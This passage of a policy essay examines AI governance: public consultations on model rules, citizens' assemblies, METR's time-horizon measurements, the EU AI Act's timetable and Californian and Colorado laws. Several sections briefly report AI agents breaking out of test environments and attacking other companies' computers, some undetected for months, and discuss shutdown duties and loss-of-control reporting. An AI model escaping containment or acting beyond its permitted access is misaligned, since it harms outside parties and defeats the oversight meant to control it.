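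OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate their agreement with the document because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

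Researchers, and in some cases a model, turned those disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided which to adopt through an internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, describes one adopted change, which clarifies that models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content more closely to particular people, and a large share wanted to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the proposal on tailored political content as too risky and deferred the one on erotica.

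Both decisions are defensible. A person ranking answers to a single prompt has no reason to think about the effects of a campaign sending a million tailored messages, and OpenAI admits that its study did not ask participants to consider such effects. But it could have explained the problem to them and asked again. It also did not check its final proposals with the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised the clarification as what they had asked for.

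In January 2026, the company built on the same participants' answers in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Researchers wrote some of the criteria in advance, and the participants wrote the others. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the criteria included citing evidence from real trials and not implying that poorer people are lazy. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore predicted one person's choice only modestly well, but they matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons.

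Outsiders can use this dataset to measure how far a model departs from what the participants wanted. The dataset doesn't oblige OpenAI to close the gap, and Hitzig and colleagues state that the criteria represent the views of the participants, "not OpenAI". When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it said that it writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, while developers and users give instructions within those limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

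### Who could ignore the answer

| Exercise | Participants | Who chose the question | Who could ignore the answer | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic | Probably one principle in Claude 3's constitution |
| Taiwan's deliberative poll, 2024 | 447 citizens | Digital ministry and its university partners | The ministry, the legislature and the platforms | Meeting with AI companies; possible influence on a fraud law |
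| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | OpenAI | At least one clarification to the Model Spec |
| CoVal, 2026 | The same group, plus 297 newcomers for the follow-up | OpenAI | OpenAI | Public dataset |
| Snohomish County's assembly, 2026 | 40 residents | County government | County government | 35 recommendations |

In every case, the body that consulted the public could ignore what it heard, so it is easy to suspect that consultation is mostly publicity. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a warning, based on experience in Singapore and the Obama administration, that online platforms can generate engagement without real influence unless an institution commits to act.

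The suspicion is partly unfair to the companies. A firm that wanted only good publicity would not have released the data that lets critics check its work, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did, or written so frankly about its study's weaknesses. Still, the effects on products are small, and the companies have not followed through well. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 programme of "democratic inputs", which funded ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants, and thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. In 2022 Meta held online deliberations on harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and it later ran two smaller forums on generative AI. Landemore makes a similar complaint about these one-off pilots and wants Meta to turn them into a standing institution.

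Outside AI, a government's commitment to act on citizens' proposals has made a difference. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament put the question to a referendum, and voters repealed the ban in 2018. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' climate convention "without filter", but his government then dropped or weakened many of them. An AI company could at least promise in advance either to adopt any proposal above a certain level of support or to publish its reasons for refusing. It could then still reject dangerous proposals, but it would have to explain itself if it rejected inconvenient ones.

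### Competence and speed

Citizens may be able to judge a risk even if they can't investigate it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this distinction well. Suppose Heron agents start breaking into hospital computers. A panel of residents meeting at weekends couldn't work out why in time, and giving them the details they would need to try might spread the method. But the panel could have decided months earlier how much disruption officials may cause by shutting Heron down, and could judge afterwards whether they stayed within that limit.

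A panel that sets limits in advance still has to finish before the emergency, and a worldwide process could take years. Landemore therefore proposes starting with a consultation through chatbots that people already use, which could within months produce a draft statement of what AI should and should not do. People would then discuss the draft with one another online to test and correct it. Citizens' assemblies would follow in each country, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could ratify or replace the result. No court could enforce the statement, but she hopes it would gain authority over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

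The fast stage has serious problems, most of which Landemore acknowledges. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but billions of people use no chatbot. The models that would summarise the answers are also biased. She cites *The Economist*'s comparison of 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries, in which some models were more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. But women had to fight for that correction for a century or more, and a draft that AI companies have already adopted might be just as hard to correct.

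*Habermolt* (2026) goes further by describing a public platform where AI agents, each starting from one person's views, deliberate on people's behalf. This removes the limit on how many people can take part, since participants don't have to set aside three weekends. However, people are supposed to learn from deliberation and sometimes change their minds, and it isn't clear that a person has conceded a point when their agent concedes it without them.

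### An assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal would have citizens help decide how fast frontier AI should advance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly independent of the companies and national governments. The essay appeared in September, shortly after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said the industry needed to pace frontier development.

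Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", in which everyone does best by cooperating but will cooperate only if they trust the others to do so too. Suppose that two companies each get 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A company should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The companies don't need a world government to force them to hold back if each has enough assurance that the other will. They argue that this assurance requires verification and a witness all sides find credible, and that evaluators chosen by the companies can't reassure a rival government.

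The conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better by racing whatever it expected the other to do, and assurance would not help. Someone who thinks the first company to build superintelligence wins everything will put the value of racing alone very high. Even in a true stag hunt, an assembly of ordinary citizens could propose a fair limit but could not see whether a laboratory was secretly exceeding it. Inspectors would have to check, and governments would have to let them in.

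No such assembly exists for AI yet. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were setting up a global assembly, but with climate as its first subject. In July 2026, a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI published a white paper, along with recommendations for including citizens' deliberation in the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By September it was designing a toolkit that local groups could use to hold community assemblies without waiting for governments to agree.

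## How fast AI advances and how fast laws are made

Every remedy described so far takes time to put in place, and how much that delay matters depends on how far AI advances in the meantime. Researchers have measured AI progress with some care, but fewer people have looked closely at how fast laws are made, although the dates needed to measure it are public. People who say that governance is falling behind usually compare a chart of rapid AI progress with an anecdote about a slow legislature.

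### What a time horizon measures

The steep chart usually comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It shows each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do most of its tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model six tries at every task and fits a curve to the results:

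$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *b* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour one.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models usually finish much faster, so it doesn't mean that a model can work alone for four hours. The chance of success also varies from one four-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for someone new to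 the project, who needs longer than a colleague who already knows the code.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

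The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in timing people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

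Measurements of AI capability are least reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Timing one person on a 27-hour task takes most of a working week, so measurement gets slower and more expensive as models improve and need longer tasks to test them.

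The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent very different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. A model with twice the horizon can do longer tasks, but we can't conclude that it is twice as capable.

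### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because a computer has to be able to score them. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Some of METR's newer tests call for judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

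In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. On that evidence, the agents' time horizon is a few hours on OpenAI's real research, compared with 27 hours on METR's tests.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap between benchmark results and OpenAI's internal data undermines the famous charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, he puts the frontier horizon at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which would be about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction and some tasks that researchers hand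 to an agent may be impossible for anyone. Naam makes a good case that test horizons overstate what models can do unaided at work, but a weaker one that progress is slow, since OpenAI's 46% was up from 23% in March.

### What forecasters expected

A legislature writing an AI law for three years ahead has to rely on a forecast of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

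| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
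| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

The last row matters most for the pacing problem. Forecasters badly underestimated what AI could do and how much people would pay for it, but they were right that the wider economy would change little. Todd also graded his own work, and a different choice of questions would give a different score.

It is also easy to overestimate how fast AI is advancing. Early in 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* concluded that its original forecast, a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, was too low because a model had reached 12 hours within weeks. In November, METR measured 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, although it used different tasks.

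### The European timetable

The EU's AI Act is the best test of how fast a legislature can regulate AI, because it is broad, binding and already partly in force. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
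| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states reach a deal, which includes duties for general-purpose models |
| July 12, 2024 | The EU publishes the act |
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, without fines |
| July 27, 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment, takes effect |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
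| December 2, 2026 | A ban on "nudification" apps applies |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The first proposal for the EU AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The member states and Parliament added one during the negotiations. The slow procedure gave legislators time to notice that the technology had changed, whereas if they had finished in 2022, they would have had to start again.

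Under that chapter, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers have more duties for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations to have. They must notify the Commission, test the models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict it or order it off the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels "the world's top AI regulator"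 on the day those powers began.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models 64 months after it first proposed the act and 44 months after ChatGPT appeared. That is slow, but the duties for these models took effect on the date set in the act. The duties that were delayed concern high-risk uses of AI.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk duties partly by following technical standards, and those that did would be legally presumed to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, more than three years after the request, and were still working on the rest. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities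 that would enforce the act.

The Digital Omnibus gave everyone more time to comply. It also simplified the duties of smaller organisations, in response to a wider argument about competitiveness that ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes. Parliament adopted the amendment in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' final approval at the end of that month. The amendment took effect six days before the original deadline. A bank with a credit-scoring model therefore had to spend the first half of the year preparing for a deadline that might be postponed.

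Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. Both she and people who want tougher rules have reason to object to the delay. Companies will still face any badly designed duties in 2027, and people who apply for jobs and loans will go without the protection of any well-designed ones until then.

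### Sixteen months in doublings

The first high-risk duties moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that is 16 ÷ 3.6, or about 4.4 doublings:

$$2^{16/3.6} \approx 22$$

A 27-hour horizon would grow 22-fold to about 590 hours, or nearly 15 weeks of full-time work. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 16-fold, and if it doubled every seven months, which is closer to the trend from 2019 to 2025, it would grow about fivefold. A 590-hour horizon would also be hard to confirm, because METR would have to pay people to spend 15 weeks on each task.

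This comparison is a poor measure of harm. A recruiter's CV-sorting software can reject women unfairly with a time horizon of ten minutes, and extending the horizon to 15 weeks wouldn't make it proportionally more unfair. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives other examples of high-risk uses, including exam scoring, robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport. The delay may have done considerable harm to someone turned down for a loan by a faulty model, but it makes very little difference to someone worried about an AI takeover, because the duties on high-risk uses don't target the training of frontier models.

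### Congress and some faster lawmakers

Congress has no comparable law to delay. It first met in January 2025, and by mid-September 2026 none of the 11 AI bills in Saxena's count had reached the House floor. This is weak evidence that AI in particular advances too fast for legislators, because most bills on any subject die. Fewer than 2% of those introduced in the previous Congress became law.

Congress can move faster when it agrees. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Senators introduced it in June 2024, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Platforms then had another year to set up a process for removing the images within 48 hours. The bill addressed a familiar wrong with sympathetic victims, and it had few opponents in either party. Hardly any of this is true of a bill about what a frontier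 developer does with a model before release.

Other lawmakers have been quicker still. California enacted SB 53 less than nine months after a senator introduced the bill, though the governor had vetoed a stricter one the year before. Chinese regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and had the final ones in force by August. They didn't need an elected parliament's agreement, and few democracies would want to copy that. Still, efforts to regulate AI have taken anywhere from four months to more than five years. Much of the delay comes from disagreement and procedure, which people can change without slowing AI down.

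### Capability and effect

If AI causes harm mainly when people adopt it, adoption is the better measure of how quickly most laws are needed. Around a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

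These figures fit the argument that diffusion is slow. Time horizons rose from one hour to 27, but the share of companies earning more because of AI did not jump comparably. However, the surveys measure whether organisations use AI at all, so they miss a firm that switches from a chatbot that drafts emails to an agent that can change the firm's accounts. They also provide almost no information about misuse or about use inside frontier developers. A legislature that sets its pace by business adoption will regulate hiring software roughly on time, but will be late to regulate how frontier developers use AI internally.

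### Two international assessments

Governments have pooled expertise to try to agree on what the evidence about AI shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, found that capabilities had kept improving, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, though models still failed at some simple tasks. It found no clear change in overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for young workers in exposed jobs such as writing. It also found that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntarily, and the report found little evidence on how well the safeguards worked in practice.

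The report is authoritative, but it doesn't independently confirm how fast AI is advancing. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that METR's chart is one of the report's key references, so someone who cites both the report and the chart is partly citing the same measurements twice.

The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to review research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and give governments a yearly summary, without telling them what to do. Member states agreed to create the panel in September 2024, settled its terms in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, so 17 months passed before it could begin assessing the evidence. A yearly report will describe models that developers have already replaced, but a year is a reasonable interval for questions whose answers change more slowly, such as how AI affects employment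 in poorer countries.

### Ways to speed up the law

The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the 10^25 FLOP training-compute threshold without a new law. But delegated work can still be slow, and in Europe the standards bodies became the bottleneck. A code of practice for general-purpose models was quicker. Independent experts began drafting it in the autumn of 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about two months late. A company that follows the code doesn't get the presumption of compliance that a full standard would give it, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models. For a technology that changes this quickly, a legally weaker code that takes ten months seems better than a standard that takes more than three years.

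Deadlines work only if missing them has a consequence for the right party. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines without penalty, while companies faced a legal duty without the guidance meant to explain it. A 1984 American law handled this better. It required the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste in stages, and banned dumping untreated waste on land if the agency failed to finish by May 1990. This gave industry a strong reason to help the agency finish, and the last standards came out that month. Kornbluh's default rules for AI would work the same way. They would suit audits and incident reports, where a sensible default is easy to write, better than they would suit tests for dangerous capabilities, which scientists have yet to invent.

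If a law expires after three years, legislators have to look at it again, which partly addresses Thierer's worry about outdated rules. But Congress has trouble passing AI bills at all, so a useful protection could disappear because Congress didn't find time to vote on renewing it. It would be safer to let only the technical numbers, such as compute thresholds, expire unless an agency renews them.

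Governments can also use AI to speed up their own work. In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that it found nearly the same themes as officials did. An agency could use a similar tool to compare safety frameworks or spot an unannounced change in one. This would shorten the months an agency spends reading and drafting. AI would have saved much less time in the European negotiations, which were slow because 27 governments and a parliament had to agree. An agency that relied on a frontier developer's model to write rules for that developer would also need someone able to check the draft.

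### What evidence would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement about how far law lags behind AI is about when to start counting. An app that undressed women in photographs caused a scandal in 2019, and the EU's ban on such apps began to apply in December 2026, more than seven years later. If counting starts in January 2026, when sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok caused an international outcry, the law took 11 months. Researchers could measure the lag for many harms by recording when someone first documented each one, when it became common and when an enforceable duty began. The average gap between the second and third dates would show how quickly the law responds to visible harm, and the gap between the first and second would show how much warning legislators had.

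The most useful missing evidence about the pace of AI is how well models do real work inside frontier developers, measured by the same definitions at every company. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on a capability index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and thought AI had probably caused much of the change. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Publishing success rates by task length every three months would show whether models' performance on real work is catching up with their performance on tests.

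The most direct test would compare serious incidents with capability and adoption. If incidents rise as time horizons lengthen, while the share of businesses using AI stays near a quarter, legislators can't rely on slow adoption to give them time. If incidents rise only as more businesses use AI, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been largely right about the pace, and ordinary lawmaking may be fast enough for most harms. Both comparisons need a count of incidents that doesn't depend on companies choosing to disclose them.

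## Whether early rules do the harm their critics predict

Faster lawmaking on AI can also produce bad laws sooner. Critics predict that early rules will suppress innovation, that legislators will aim them at the wrong target, and that the largest companies will shape them to suit themselves. Governments have now written enough early rules for digital technology to allow at least a rough check of each prediction.

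### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The best-studied comparable rule is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, which took effect on May 25, 2018. It applies to any company in the world that handles the personal data of people in the EU. App developers had to get users' consent for much of what they did with data, and risked fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever was higher.

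*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019, recording each quarter which were still available and roughly how many people had installed them. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

Losing an old app that hardly anyone used does the public little harm, but losing new ones may do much more, because developers can't tell in advance which will succeed. If they could, the law would deter only apps that were going to fail, whereas if success were pure luck, halving the number of new apps would also halve the number of hits. The data were closer to the second case, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues estimated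 that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by 32%. Their estimate doesn't include the value of privacy, though they found that apps became less intrusive, partly continuing an earlier trend.

Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had begun its first big purge of outdated apps at about the same time. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, well before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, nearly as many as before it. Google's purge therefore probably explains much of the disappearance of apps from the Play Store.

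The objection is much weaker against the finding on new apps, because their numbers fell by about half at Apple too. But the fall began in 2017, months before the law applied. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues argue, or the market may have been filling up. Because the law reached apps worldwide, there are few unaffected apps for comparison. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The law clearly did some harm to innovation, but 47.2% is not a reliable measure of how much.

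Italy offers a cleaner comparison, though over a much shorter period. At the end of March 2023, its privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. Taking away a tool people rely on evidently reduces output at once, but a four-week ban can't show how a permanent rule would affect invention.

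### Frontier models so far

GDPR imposed fixed costs on a huge number of small developers. A €5,000 legal bill can force an app that earns €3,000 a year to shut down. California's SB 53, by contrast, puts its heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If complying took 50 full-time staff at $500,000 each, the annual cost of $25 million would be 5% of revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.05% for one that earns $50 billion.

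Those numbers are invented, because reliable estimates for frontier developers are scarce. Cost forecasts for the EU's AI Act differed widely. The European Commission expected the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 to comply. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the Commission's cost study replied that the think tank had misused their figures.

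Delaying a release can cost a company far more than paperwork. If a new model would add $10 billion a year to a company's revenue, each week of delay would cost about $190 million. A four-week test before release would cost about 30 times as much as the 50 staff. The worry about lost innovation is therefore a much stronger objection to pre-release approval than to a disclosure law.

Companies have held AI products back from Europe. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after its American and British launch. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next model, which would handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both cases were mainly about data protection. Losing access to useful products harmed Europeans, but the companies kept developing them.

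Nothing so visible has followed SB 53. Since the law took effect in January 2026, developers have kept releasing frontier models, and the time horizons that METR measures have kept doubling every few months. A large slowdown would be hard to reconcile with this record, but a small one could go undetected because nobody can observe 2026 without the law. The evidence on whether companies are leaving California is also poor. When Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the same number two years later, possibly because no company left or because nobody updated the figure.

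### SB 1047, its veto and its partial revival

The bill Newsom vetoed was SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, who went on to write SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy of the model they controlled. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

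In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of their use. He said a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, while a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom was partly right. SB 1047 identified companies by a compute threshold, a measure that was bound to become outdated, and newer ways of improving models have weakened it. Even so, a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. But SB 1047 targeted the right companies, since the incidents that changed Newsom's mind came from them. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' computers.

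On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including some from the vetoed bill. The order created no new duties for developers. The agencies' recommendations came out two months later, and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists the details.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Order and recommendations, autumn 2026 |
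|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement | Developer must demonstrate the ability; state could order its use |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | None required | Licensed auditors, perhaps based in the laboratories |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 48 hours for critical incidents |
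| Model acts on its own but injures nobody | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Rarely reportable | Reportable in "a range of loss-of-control incidents" |

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the shutdown duty would have applied from 2025. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, so the veto may have delayed that duty by about three years. The delay may have mattered less than its length suggests, because a shutdown duty can't help until someone notices the agent, and according to the State of California, some agents hacked other companies undetected for months. Outside audits and the broader definition of an incident were more likely to help.

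The state also learned more after the veto, when Newsom convened the experts whose report led to SB 53. The new proposals improve on the earlier shutdown proposal because they would have outsiders keep checking that the mechanism works. For now, though, waiting has also left California with a worse definition of an incident.

### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, regulated AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that built or used such "high-risk" systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect.

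Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025, and at a special session that August they delayed the start date from February to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the law. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Governor Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189.

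The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the attorney general was still preparing detailed rules in October and that the state had suspended enforcement during the lawsuit.

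PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift in focus from the technology to its outcomes. But EPIC, a privacy group, points out that legislators removed the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with compulsory risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. That duty was the part of the old law most directly concerned with outcomes. A landlord using software to screen tenants would have had to check it for bias beforehand. Now a rejected tenant learns that software was involved and can correct wrong information about themselves. Civil rights law still forbids the discrimination, but the tenant has to discover it before they can challenge it.

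The change has one clear advantage. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) calls the new law narrower and more workable, since it no longer risks treating every business tool with some AI in it as high-risk. No one can know whether the old law would have hurt Colorado's economy, because no company ever had to obey it. Some companies presumably spent money preparing for it before it was replaced.

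Colorado's experience counts against the prediction that early mistakes become permanent. Legislators there replaced the law within two years, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they applied. But both changes came before the rules could gain the defenders Thierer warns about.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Regulatory capture is hard to prove, because a company that asks for a rule may want the same thing as the public. Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal bill is a useful case because Politico published it on October 16, 2026, and anyone can read what the company asked for. A company spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals Anthropic had been making openly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

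Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine frontier developers periodically. The developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then block the model only by persuading a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's.

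Safety advocates objected to nearly every step. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves, without meeting any standards or holding a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and the bill would override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

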